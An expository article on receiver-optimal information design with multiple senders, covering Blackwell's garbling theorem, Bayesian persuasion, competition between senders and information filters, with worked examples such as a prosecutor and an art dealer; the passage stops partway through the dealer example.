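# Receiver-optimal information design with multiple senders: how garbling the senders' signals can raise the receiver's payoff

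## Signals, garbling, and why noise can help only when senders respond to it

Information design is a branch of economic theory about who should learn what before a decision. In the basic setting, a *receiver* must choose an action, and one or more *senders* have or can produce information relevant to her choice and care what she chooses. For example, the receiver might be a judge and the sender a prosecutor, or the receiver a buyer and the sender a dealer. Senders may therefore withhold or distort what they know to influence the receiver, and she knows that they may.

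Receiver-optimal design means choosing the arrangement that gives the receiver her highest payoff. In some situations she does better when somebody adds random noise to what the senders know, or to what they tell her, even though noise destroys information. In the ordinary case, however, noise never helps her.

### A fixed signal

Suppose a factory manager must either ship a batch of parts or scrap it. The better action depends on whether the batch is sound or faulty, which she does not know. This unknown fact is the *state*. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each state before seeing any evidence, here one half for each. She earns 1 for the right action (shipping a sound batch or scrapping a faulty one) and 0 for the wrong one. Her *expected payoff*, the average of her possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, therefore equals her chance of acting correctly. With no evidence,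 that chance is 50%.

Now she gets a test that is right 90% of the time. A *signalling policy*, which statisticians call an experiment, is a rule giving the probability of each signal in each state. For this test it is a small table:

| State | "pass" | "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Faulty | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After a signal, she revises her prior by Bayes's rule. The new probability of a state, its *posterior*, equals the prior times the probability of the signal in that state, divided by the overall probability of the signal. After a "pass", the posterior for a sound batch is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. So she ships after a pass, scraps after a fail, and is right 90% of the time. Her two possible posteriors for "sound", 0.9 and 0.1, average to the prior of 0.5. Under every signalling policy, the average posterior, weighted by the probability of each signal, equals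 the prior.

Suppose a careless clerk copies the result onto a form but writes the opposite result 20% of the time, and the manager sees only the form. This is a *garbling*, meaning that the signal passes through random noise that depends on the state only through the signal. (A clerk who looked at the parts and corrected false passes would be adding information, so his changes would not be a garbling.) In the matrix notation of QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a garbling multiplies the table of the original test by a stochastic (or Markov) matrix Q, which has no negative entries and whose rows each sum to 1. The clerk's Q has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it. A sound batch gets a "pass" on the form with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a faulty batch gets a "fail" with the same probability. The manager is now right 74% of the time, and her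 posteriors have moved towards the prior, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.74 and 0.26.

She can't recover the lost accuracy by processing the form differently. The only matrix that turns the 74% table back into the 90% table has entries of 4/3 and −1/3, which can't be probabilities.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that a garbled signal is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision. In the example, a manager who has the original result can roll the dice herself, produce a form with the same error rates as the clerk's, and act on it as she would have acted on the clerk's form. She can therefore get any expected payoff from the original result that she could get from the garbled one.

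The converse, that B must be a garbling of A if no decision-maker would do better with signal B than with signal A, is harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the result for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Together the two directions make up Blackwell's theorem: B is a garbling of A exactly when no decision-maker, whatever her actions and payoffs, prefers B to A.

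Green and Stokey (1978) point out in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* that the prior does not affect the ranking, so long as it gives every state a positive probability. In one of their numerical examples, a signal with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) is multiplied by a matrix with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1), which gives a signal with rows (0.48, 0.52) and (0.69, 0.31). The matrix mostly swaps the names of the signals, which does no harm to a receiver who knows about the swap and can read them the other way round. The rest of its effect is noise, which in the manager's problem would lower her accuracy from 65% to 60.5%.

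Sometimes the loss is zero. If the manager had started out 95% sure that the batch was sound, she would ship it even after a "fail" from the 90% test, because she would still be about 68% sure of it. She would ship whatever the result, so the test would have no value to her and the clerk's mistakes would do no harm.

Many pairs of signals have no ranking. For example, one test might pass every sound batch but catch only half of the faulty ones, while another fails every faulty batch but also half of the sound ones. Either makes the manager right 75% of the time. If shipping a faulty batch would ruin her, she prefers the second test, because every batch it passes is sound. If scrapping a sound batch would ruin her, she prefers the first, because every batch it fails is faulty. So neither test is a garbling of the other. QuantEcon warns that ranking signals by mutual information, the standard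 measure in information theory, does not imply a ranking in Blackwell's sense.

### When a sender chooses the signal

So far the test has been fixed, and the clerk's errors do not change how the laboratory runs it. If someone with a stake in the manager's decision replaced the laboratory, he would choose the table of probabilities based on how he expects the manager to respond. His choice would also depend on how far he can commit himself in advance.

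In *cheap talk*, the sender already has private information and cannot commit in advance to what he will say about it. His messages don't directly affect his payoff, and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model, in which the sender observes a number and disagrees to some degree with the receiver about the best action. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In every equilibrium of this game, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval his number is in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver's payoff in the equilibrium with the most intervals rises as the two players' preferences become more similar.

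Cheap-talk games tend to have several equilibria. There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows and the receiver ignores them. Comparing games therefore requires a rule for choosing an equilibrium in each, and the usual rule in this literature is to choose the one that is best for the receiver.

In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender publicly commits to a signalling policy before anyone knows the state, and the receiver sees both the policy and the resulting signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) introduces the model with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. Both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests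 to order, and must by law report the full outcome.

If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts the guilty 30% and is always right. He can do better for himself than either. She convicts whenever her posterior for guilt reaches 0.5 (the model lets her break ties in his favour). Let the investigation report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a share q of the innocent ones. Her posterior after a "guilty" report is

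0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which stays at 0.5 or above as long as q is at most 3/7. He picks 3/7. The report then comes out "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing perfectly well that only 30% are guilty.

In the 40% of cases with an "innocent" report, she is certain and right. In the 60% with a "guilty" report, she is right half the time. Her overall chance of being right is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as if she had seen no evidence, even though the evidence was real and she updated on it correctly.

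The prosecutor's investigation is a garbling of the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that the same holds for persuasion in general if we define the state as the most informative finding the sender could produce, because choosing a policy then amounts to choosing how much to garble that finding. Here the prosecutor's garbling lowers the judge's chance of a correct decision from 100% to 70%, and the prosecutor keeps all the benefit.

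Without commitment, the prosecutor could say anything after seeing the evidence. He would always say "guilty", so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Commitment raises his conviction rate from zero to 60%. The judge is right 70% of the time in both cases, though that can change once a defence lawyer gathers evidence too. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives a sender a larger gain.

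Full commitment is a strong assumption, but some institutions come close to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court ruling that requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence favouring the accused, and the rule that researchers register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies an intermediate case, in which an official report binds a leader only with some probability. Otherwise the leader picks the message, and the audience cannot tell which has happened.

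### What a filter costs and what must outweigh it

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) sets out the trade-off in garbling a sender's messages on their way to the receiver. If the message came from nature, the receiver would always do at least as well seeing the message itself as seeing a noisy version. But a sender knows how much of his message will get through and chooses it accordingly, so less transparency may lead him to send a more informative message.

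It helps to separate these two things. Write V(σ, Q) for the receiver's expected payoff when the senders follow the strategies σ, their messages pass through the noise Q, and she makes the best use of what arrives. Write I for no noise. If introducing Q moves the senders from σ to σ′, the change in her payoff is the sum of two parts:

- direct effect = V(σ, Q) − V(σ, I)
- behavioural effect = V(σ′, Q) − V(σ, Q)

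By Blackwell's theorem, garbling the signals cannot raise the receiver's payoff if the senders' behavior stays fixed. The receiver gains only if the senders respond to the noise in a way that raises the receiver's payoff by more than the garbling itself lowers it.

In the factory example, the clerk still miscopies 20% of results, but a supplier now chooses the test. If the clerk copied every result correctly, the supplier would run a test that is only 60% accurate. With the same test, the clerk's errors would cut the manager's accuracy to 56%. If those errors led the supplier to run a 90% accurate test instead, her accuracy would be 74%. The direct effect is −4 points and the behavioural effect is +18, for a net gain of 14 points. She breaks even if the supplier raises the test's accuracy to two thirds. Even a perfect test gets her only to 80% through this clerk, so the filter cannot help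 her if the supplier already gives her 80% or more without it. For the same reason, no filter can improve on a *fully revealing equilibrium*, in which the receiver learns the state.

Noise may not help the receiver even when the sender responds by revealing more. If a court clerk flips the prosecutor's report 20% of the time, and everybody knows it, a "guilty" report under the old investigation leaves the judge's posterior at about 0.43, and she never convicts. The prosecutor therefore has to run a more informative investigation. The largest share of innocent defendants he can label guilty and still get convictions falls from 3/7 to 5/21. He still wins convictions 48% of the time, and the judge is still right 70% of the time. The noise doesn't change her accuracy directly, and the prosecutor's response doesn't change it either, because he reveals only enough extra information to offset the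 clerk's errors and leave her indifferent after a "guilty" report.

More precise information can hurt the receiver by changing what senders do, just as noise can help her. Green (1982), in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, studied a decision-maker who depends on an agent's report and found that giving the agent better information can leave her worse off. However, when both information structures have only two possible observations, her ranking of them always agrees with Blackwell's, however many states and actions there are. Green and Stokey (2007), in *A two-person game of information transmission*, likewise conclude that better information need not improve welfare in a game between an informed player and a decision-maker. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines games with several senders, or with outside information for the receiver, and uses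 one mechanism to explain why senders reveal more in some settings and less in others.

Blackwell's ranking was designed for a single decision-maker, and theorists are still working on a replacement for games. In *Comparison of Oracles*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) rank public sources of information by a stricter standard, under which one source dominates another if, in every game, it can match the set of equilibrium outcomes that the other induces.

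### Where noise can enter

With one sender, the mapping from states to actions is a product of four matrices, X σ Q ρ. X describes what the sender observes in each state, σ what he says after each observation, Q what the receiver sees after each message, and ρ what she does after seeing it. The sender controls σ, and noise can enter through any of the other three.

Noise in X is an *information filter*, a limit on what the sender knows. In *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) give the example of an art dealer whose piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake that experts would struggle to spot, or a bad fake that an expert would spot easily. The buyer wants only an original. The dealer is happy to sell the good fake as well, but selling the bad one would ruin his reputation. If he can tell all three apart,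 he will recommend both the original and the good fake, so the buyer never buys and both get a payoff of 0. If he knows only whether the piece is genuine, he will recommend only originals, because any fake might be the bad one. The buyer then believes him, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3.

The direct effect needs a slightly different definition here, because the filter changes what the dealer observes and it makes little sense to hold fixed his rule for turning observations into words. It is better defined as the filter's effect on the receiver's payoff when the sender reports everything he knows. By Blackwell's theorem, this effect is never positive. In the dealer's case it is zero, because the receiver only needs to know whether the item is genuine. Her whole gain comes from the change in what the dealer says when he holds a good fake.

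Noise in Q is a *message filter*. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) trace the idea to an example Roger Myerson published in 1991. Two players cannot communicate through reliable messages, but they can through a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, she cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt sustains an outcome that both players prefer to no communication.

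Noise in ρ is a randomised response, and it requires *receiver commitment*, which means that the receiver announces a binding rule, before the senders move, for how she will act on what she learns. Green's decision-maker commits to the probability of each action after each report. The direct drawback is that, after seeing the report, she will sometimes take an action she knows is not her best. Green shows that the best plan may even put some probability on an action that is dominated for her, because the threat or promise of it gets the agent to report truthfully. With commitment, a receiver can achieve anything she could with a message filter, because she can bind herself to act as if she had seen the blurred message. Whitmeyer therefore uses the payoff under commitment as an upper bound on what blurring can achieve.

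## What competing senders reveal when nothing is filtered

How much a filter can add depends on how much the senders would reveal without it. With only a prosecutor to inform her, the judge was right 70% of the time. Adding a defence lawyer can raise that to 100%, which a filter cannot improve. But competing senders do not always reveal that much, and a filter can help only when they reveal less. The senders here all commit publicly to their signalling policies, as in Bayesian persuasion.

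### A prosecutor against a defence lawyer

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, add to the trial a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and the judge still convicts at a posterior of 0.5 or more. The two lawyers choose their investigations at the same time, and the judge sees both sets of results. A defence lawyer acting alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone.

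Neither that outcome nor the prosecutor's 60% conviction rate holds when both lawyers take part. If the evidence leaves the judge with a posterior p of at least 0.5 but less than 1, she convicts for certain. If the defence lawyer then reveals the truth, she convicts only with probability p, so the defence gains. At the prosecutor's preferred posterior of 0.5, this cuts convictions from 60% of defendants to 30%. If p is above 0 but below 0.5, the judge acquits for certain, and the prosecutor gains by revealing the truth, which wins him a conviction with probability p. (He can raise this to 2p by running an investigation that moves her posterior to either 0 or 0.5.) One of the lawyers therefore wants to add evidence at every posterior except 0 and 1. The judge ends up certain and always right, so no filter can improve her decisions.

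The same check works for any finite number of states. Let w(p) be a sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on the posterior p, and W(p) the highest expected payoff he could get by arranging further evidence before the receiver acts. If w(p) = W(p), he has no reason to add evidence at p. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, with two or more senders, a set of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior is an equilibrium outcome exactly when w(p) = W(p) for every sender at every posterior in the set. They consider only equilibria in which no sender randomises over policies. If the condition holds, all the senders can run the same investigation. None of them can withdraw information, because the others supply it too, and none wants to add any. In the trial, the prosecutor is satisfied at 0 and from 0.5 to 1, while the defence lawyer is satisfied at 1 and from 0 to just below 0.5, so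 both are satisfied only at 0 and 1.

This argument assumes that each lawyer can add evidence exactly where he wants it. The defence lawyer might, for instance, order a DNA test only when the prosecutor's investigation returns "guilty". The argument also assumes that investigations cost nothing, that the lawyers start with no private information, and that neither can add noise to the other's evidence. But the judge need not see the results directly. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) prove in *Competition in Persuasion* that the outcomes are the same if each sender sees his own results privately and can hide them but not forge them.

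### When the senders have something to hide together

The two lawyers may also share an interest. In another version of the trial, Gentzkow and Kamenica suppose that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and that the judge, who should convict if the CIA got the confession legally, doesn't know whether it did so or used torture. Any information revealed in court also helps terrorist organisations train their members to resist interrogation, which both lawyers want to prevent. If they give this aim a weight c between 4 and 25, both are satisfied at posteriors of at most 1/2 − 1/√c or at least 1/2 + 1/√c.

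With c = 16, for example, these ranges run from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1. In the least informative equilibrium, the judge's posterior is 0.25 in 90% of cases and 0.75 in the other 10%, so she is right only 75% of the time. If the lawyers colluded, they would reveal nothing, and she would be right 70% of the time.

Full revelation is an equilibrium in this case too, as it always is when two or more senders can each reveal everything. This holds even if all of them dislike disclosure, because no sender can undo what another has revealed. So if we always pick the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, a filter can never help against such senders. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this kind of prediction "seemingly unappealing". When one equilibrium is less informative than another in Blackwell's sense, every sender likes it at least as much, so there is a case for expecting the least informative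 equilibria instead. If those are played, a filter in the terrorism trial could gain the judge up to 25 percentage points. Much of the case for filtering committed senders therefore depends on which equilibrium one expects them to play.

Senders can also agree about one part of the state and disagree about another. In an advertising example, two firms each sell a product, and there are three possibilities: both products are bad, both are good, or only the second is good. The firms can advertise facts about either product. In every equilibrium the consumer learns whether only the second product is good, because the firms have opposite interests in her knowing this. If not, she may not learn whether both are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think both are good.

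### When competition cannot reduce information

In the 2016 revision of *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica look for a condition under which competition cannot reduce information, whatever the senders want. They call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each sender, taking the others' policies as given, can produce any feasible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. Suppose each sender can pay for any number of independent runs of a standard test. If the others pay for three, the remaining sender can raise the total to any higher number. A cap on each sender's runs would break the condition, because two senders could then produce more evidence together than either could alone. Requiring anyone who tests to do at least two runs would also break it, because a sender could not raise the total from two to three.

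Their main theorem compares competition with collusion, in which the senders jointly choose the outcome with the highest total payoff. It assumes that there is only one such outcome. In a Blackwell-connected setting, the collusive outcome is never more informative than an equilibrium. If it were, at least one sender would prefer it to the equilibrium, because it gives the senders a higher total payoff. He could bring it about himself by adding evidence, because it would also be more informative than what the other senders reveal. He would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the senders were in equilibrium.

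The converse also holds. If a setting is not Blackwell-connected, some sender cannot reach a particular outcome alone, even though it is more informative than what the others reveal. Suppose he prefers that outcome to all others and prefers silence to anything he can reach alone, while the other senders are indifferent. Collusion then reveals more than competition.

This can also happen with more ordinary preferences, as in an example with two drug companies. Each drug is highly effective for a given patient with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking one only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing. The table gives the share of patients who buy from company 1 and from company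 2.

| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. Patients therefore learn nothing, and the cautious half of them never buy. If the companies colluded, both would reveal, and each would sell to 34% of patients. The setting is not Blackwell-connected, because neither company can test the other's drug. If each could test the other's drug, each would gain by exposing its rival's failures, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

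In another example, hiding information from the public solves the problem. Two news companies cover a breaking event. Each can publish immediately, using only public information, or investigate first. Good reporters finish an investigation sooner than poor ones, so the delay reveals their quality, and each company has only a one in four chance of having good reporters. A company that investigates while its rival publishes immediately therefore looks better only one time in four. If both companies value accuracy for its own sake, but not enough to outweigh this risk, both publish immediately.

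Now suppose an embargo holds back every report until the slowest investigation could have finished. The public can no longer infer anything about the reporters from delay, so both companies investigate. The embargo is a message filter, since it hides when each report was ready. Hiding the timing does not itself deprive the public of any information, because nobody was investigating before and the delays were uninformative. In the model, the public's information about the event becomes three times as precise.

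Even in a Blackwell-connected setting, competition may produce information that is less valuable to the receiver than what collusion would produce. The theorem excludes only equilibria that are less informative than collusion in Blackwell's ranking, and that ranking cannot compare every pair of outcomes. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which the state has two parts, A and B, each equally likely to take either of two values. The receiver gets 1 for guessing B correctly and 0.01 for guessing A correctly. She can also decline to guess A and receive two thirds of 0.01 for certain. Two senders with identical preferences want her to guess B correctly and decline to guess A.

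In one equilibrium, both senders reveal A and nothing about B. The receiver then always guesses A, so the senders get nothing. Neither sender can hide A while the other reveals it, so neither gains by revealing B as well. The receiver's expected payoff is 0.51. A single sender, or two who colluded, would reveal B and keep her unsure enough about A that she wouldn't guess it. Her expected payoff would then be about 1.007, almost twice as high.

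Adding a sender can also reduce the amount of information. Gentzkow and Kamenica show this in their earlier setting, where senders choose numbers of test runs. Sender 1 likes a total of zero best and two second best. Sender 2 likes a total of one best and two second best. With only these two senders, every equilibrium has more than two runs. At a total of zero, sender 2 would add a run, and at one, sender 1 would. At two, at least one of them would cut back. Now suppose a third sender, who does not care about the total, conducts two runs. The others conduct none, so they cannot lower the total, and they do not want to raise it. Two runs is therefore an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding a sender cannot make the least informative equilibria less informative if the setting is Blackwell-connected and all senders have access to exactly the same signals, so that one sender can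 duplicate another's evidence without adding to it.

### Separate experts

Opposing lawyers usually hire separate experts, whose errors are unrelated. A lawyer then cannot aim his evidence at the cases where the other side's expert has left doubt. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, drop the assumption that senders can correlate their evidence and assume instead that the senders' payoffs always sum to zero. Full revelation is still the only outcome in the trial.

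Suppose the defence's expert identifies some of the guilty with certainty and leaves the posterior probability of guilt at 0.1 for everyone else. On this evidence alone, the judge would convict 22% of defendants, which the defence prefers to the 30% she would convict under full revelation. But the prosecutor can hire an expert who reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for one innocent defendant in nine. A "guilty" report multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, just enough to raise a posterior of 0.1 to 0.5. The judge then convicts all the guilty and a ninth of the innocent, or about 38% of defendants.

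The prosecutor can do this whenever the defence leaves any doubt, by choosing a report strong enough to overcome the weakest case against a defendant whom the defence has not cleared. He then wins more than 30% of cases. But the defence can always limit him to 30% by revealing everything, so it leaves no doubt in any equilibrium.

Ravindran and Cui prove that every equilibrium reveals the state if and only if, for every pair of states, some sender's payoff is not a straight line as the receiver's belief moves from one state to the other. If a sender's payoff is a straight line, he does not care whether she gets more evidence about which of the two states is true. A single receiver who chooses among finitely many actions almost always learns enough to take her best action. In their lobbying example, an oil lobby and an environmental lobby inform a politician about a climate threat that is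 low, medium or high. If she would pass the same strong law for a medium threat as for a high one, the lobbies may leave her unsure which it is, but this does not lower her payoff. When the senders' payoffs only almost sum to zero, every equilibrium typically still almost reveals the state. A receiver choosing an extra expert should therefore look for one who disagrees with the others as much as possible.

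The senders do need a wide enough choice of experiments, though. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, the two states are equally likely. Sender 1 wins if the posterior is exactly 0.25 or 0.75, and sender 2 wins if it is 0.26 or 0.74. Each can use a strong test that lands on his own winning posteriors, or a weak test that barely moves beliefs. Alone, either would use his strong test, and a receiver who had to guess the state would be right about three quarters of the time. With both present, neither uses his strong test, because the rival's weak test could then move the posterior from 0.75 to 0.74 or from 0.74 to 0.75. They use their weak tests instead, and the receiver is right only 51% of the time. These payoffs are contrived, but they show that direct opposition does not guarantee more information. For almost all payoffs, however, even a narrow choice is enough if each sender can reveal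 the state outright or repeat one noisy but informative test as often as he likes.

When payoffs are not zero-sum, competition between senders with separate experts has an ambiguous effect. Ravindran and Cui report that adding a sender can create an equilibrium less informative than any that existed before, and that increasing the disagreement between two senders can do the same.

### Taking turns

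The order of moves matters too. Suppose there are two equally informative facts, and each of two senders can reveal either or both. Sender 1 most prefers that the receiver learn one fact, then neither, then both. Sender 2 most prefers neither, then both, then one. Alone, sender 1 would reveal one fact. If the two senders move at the same time, the only equilibrium reveals both facts. But suppose sender 2 moves second, after seeing sender 1's choice. If sender 1 reveals one fact, sender 2 will reveal the other. Sender 1 foresees this, so neither sender reveals anything, and the receiver learns less than from sender 1 alone.

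Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this kind of silence and refer to Fei Li and Peter Norman's *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (2015) for more on the sequential game. According to Ravindran and Cui, later work by Li and Norman shows that senders who move simultaneously never produce less information than senders who take turns. Li and Norman also consider senders who randomise over their policies. Randomisation also weakens the case for competition, because a sender who does not know which policy his rival will use cannot add exactly the evidence he wants. Collusion can then be more informative than an equilibrium, even in settings that are otherwise Blackwell-connected.

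### Rivals who control only the timing

*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) studies senders who always tell the truth and control only how often they report. The state switches at random, from 0 to 1 at rate λ and from 1 to 0 at rate μ. The receiver tries to track it, either by believing the latest report until the next one arrives or by ignoring all reports and always guessing 0, which is her best guess without reports. Sender 1 wants her to believe 1, and sender 2 wants her to believe 0. Each sender chooses a reporting rate for each state, and his two rates can add up to at most his budget, which is R₁ for sender 1 and R₂ for sender 2. Sender 2 commits to his rates first.

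Sender 1 would like to report only when the state is 1, but the receiver would then ignore the reports, because her belief would never return to 0. She listens only if reports of state 0 arrive at a combined rate of at least

m = qμ/(1 − q) − λ,

where q is the weight she puts on being right in state 0, and 1 − q the weight on being right in state 1. A single sender who wants her to believe 1 supplies exactly this minimum. She then does no better than if she ignored him, just as the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor.

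When sender 2 sends only a few truthful reports, they help only sender 1, who can cut back his own reports of state 0 and use the budget for reports of state 1. Suppose λ = 2, μ = 3 and q = 0.5, so that m = 1, and sender 1 has a budget of 2. If sender 2 stays silent, the receiver believes the state is 1 for 40% of the time. If sender 2 reports state 0 at a rate of 1, that share rises to 53%. It falls below 40% only if his rate is above 2. So sender 2 either says nothing or uses his whole budget for reports of state 0.

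If R₁ is no more than m, sender 1 cannot gain anything by reporting, and sender 2 can safely stay silent. If R₁ is larger, sender 2 spends his whole budget only when it exceeds the threshold

mφ/(φ − ψ), where φ = R₁(R₁ + λ + μ − m) and ψ = m(m + λ + μ),

and silence is always best for him if φ is no greater than ψ. In the example, φ is 12 and ψ is 6, so the threshold is 2. Below it, the receiver is right 60% of the time, the same as if she always guessed 0. At the threshold, sender 2 is indifferent between silence and full reporting, but the receiver's accuracy is 60% in one case and about 66% in the other. As his budget grows further, her accuracy approaches 76%.

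How the budget is divided also matters. With a total of 8, giving 3.5 to sender 1 and 4.5 to sender 2 gets the receiver about 73.5%, the most she can get from any reporting rates within that total. If a single sender had the whole budget, she would get 60%. These figures are for a simplified receiver who learns nothing from a long silence.

### How hard the benchmark is to compute

When senders can correlate their evidence freely, Gentzkow and Kamenica's test makes it fairly easy to work out what they would reveal without a filter, because it examines each sender's preferences separately. With independent signals and general payoffs, predicting what they would reveal is much harder. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, prove that even finding one sender's best reply to the others' policies is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless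 P = NP. This holds with only two senders, and even for an approximate answer. For a single sender, a linear program finds the best policy efficiently. Multiple senders make the problem harder because each signal from a rival leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the sender must in effect persuade many different receivers with one policy.

Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary finite game, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. One equilibrium is easy to find, however, if the receiver has a single best action in each state. In this equilibrium the senders together reveal that action, and they can do so even if each has only a few possible signals. With 1,000 actions and four senders, ten signals each are enough. Three senders can send the three digits of the action's number, and the fourth can send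 a check digit, the last digit of their sum. Any three signals then identify the action, so no sender can change it alone. (A majority of three cheap-talk senders can keep each one honest in a similar way.)

The senders may well prefer to play something other than full revelation. Hossain and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the senders' payoffs and used it to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains by slightly changing its policy. They found some that the senders prefer to full revelation.

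## Filtering what one sender knows

A single sender has no rival to expose what he hides. In cheap talk, he also can't commit in advance to what he will reveal, so he may reveal nothing useful even when both sides would gain from his honesty. An information filter can sometimes solve this by keeping certain facts from him. Arieli and colleagues find the best filter when the receiver has two actions, such as buying and not buying.

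In the model, the filter draws a signal with probabilities that depend on the state. The sender sees only this signal before he sends his message, and both players know how the filter works.

### The art dealer

In the art-dealer example, where the three types of piece are equally likely, a sale pays the two sides as follows:

| Piece | Buyer | Dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Good fake | −5 | 1 |
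| Bad fake | −5 | −5 |

If the dealer can tell all three apart, buying on his advice would give the buyer an average payoff of (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so there is no trade and both sides get 0. If he knows only whether the piece is an original, selling a fake would give him an average payoff of −2. He therefore recommends only originals, and each side gets 1/3.

The dealer has to stay ignorant for this to work. Once the buyer trusts him, he would gain by secretly having his fakes appraised and selling her the good ones. If she suspected this, she would stop buying. So she needs some reason to believe he is ignorant, such as a visible lack of expertise.

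### Why two signals are enough

When the buyer can only buy or refuse, a dealer who wants a sale sends the message most likely to produce one, and a dealer who doesn't want a sale sends the message least likely to. The strength of his preference doesn't affect which message he sends. Suppose the buyer would lose by buying after some message the dealer sends when he wants a sale. She refuses after that message, and since no other message gives him a better chance of a sale, she refuses after every message. Similarly, if she would rather buy after a message he sends when he doesn't want a sale, she buys after every message.

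In the remaining case she is willing to do what he wants after every message, and both do at least as well if she does so for certain. The best equilibrium therefore takes one of two forms. Either she ignores him and takes the action that is best on her prior, or he recommends the action he prefers and she follows. (If he is indifferent, he recommends the one she prefers.)

Ignoring the sender gives the receiver the same payoff under every filter, so we only need to find the filter that gives her the highest payoff when she follows his recommendation. That filter needs only two signals. Given any filter under which she follows him, we can replace all the signals after which he would recommend buying with a single signal, "buy", and all the others with "don't buy". He still wants a sale after "buy", because he wanted one after each of the signals it replaces. She hears only his recommendation,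 so the replacement changes nothing for her.

### Finding the best filter

Let pᵢ be the prior probability of state i, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the receiver's and the sender's gains if the receiver buys in that state. The filter signals "buy" in state i with probability xᵢ. If the receiver follows the sender, her expected payoff relative to never buying is Σ pᵢrᵢxᵢ.

The sender passes on both signals honestly if he wants a sale after "buy" and doesn't want one after "don't buy":

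Σ pᵢsᵢxᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢsᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ≤ 0.

A lemma in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) reduces these to one condition. The sender's expected payoff must be at least what he would get if the receiver always took the same action, whichever he prefers on average. The receiver follows the recommendation if she gets at least what she would get with no information.

Arieli and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the filter:

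1. In every state where the two agree on the best action, signal that action.
2. In every disputed state, signal the receiver's preferred action. If the sender's condition holds, stop.
3. Otherwise, rank the disputed states by the ratio of the receiver's loss to the sender's gain from switching to his preferred action.
4. Switch the states one at a time, starting with the lowest ratio, until the sender's condition holds. If the last switch gives him more than he needs, make it only with the probability that leaves him exactly indifferent.
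5. If the receiver would now do better by ignoring him, no filter can help, and the algorithm returns one that tells him nothing.

The ranking works because each concession buys some of the sender's honesty at a price. Suppose a filter conceded an expensive state while a cheaper one was still available. Shifting a little probability from the expensive state to the cheap one, in the proportion that keeps the sender's payoff constant, would raise the receiver's. The same argument shows that at most one state needs randomisation. The prior doesn't enter the ratio, because it scales the loss and the gain equally. With k states, sorting takes time of order k log k, and everything else takes time proportional to k. (For two senders, a linear program replaces the ranking.)

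In the dealer's case, the algorithm stops at step 2 because the good fake is the only disputed state and the dealer is already willing to give up selling it.

The dealer is less willing to hold back fakes if selling a bad one does him less harm. Suppose the buyer's payoffs are now 1, −1.5 and −5 for an original, a good fake and a bad fake, and the dealer's are 1, 1 and −0.5. Without a filter there is still no trade, since the buyer would expect (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 from a recommended piece. But telling the dealer only whether the piece is genuine no longer helps, because he expects (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 from selling a fake and so recommends everything.

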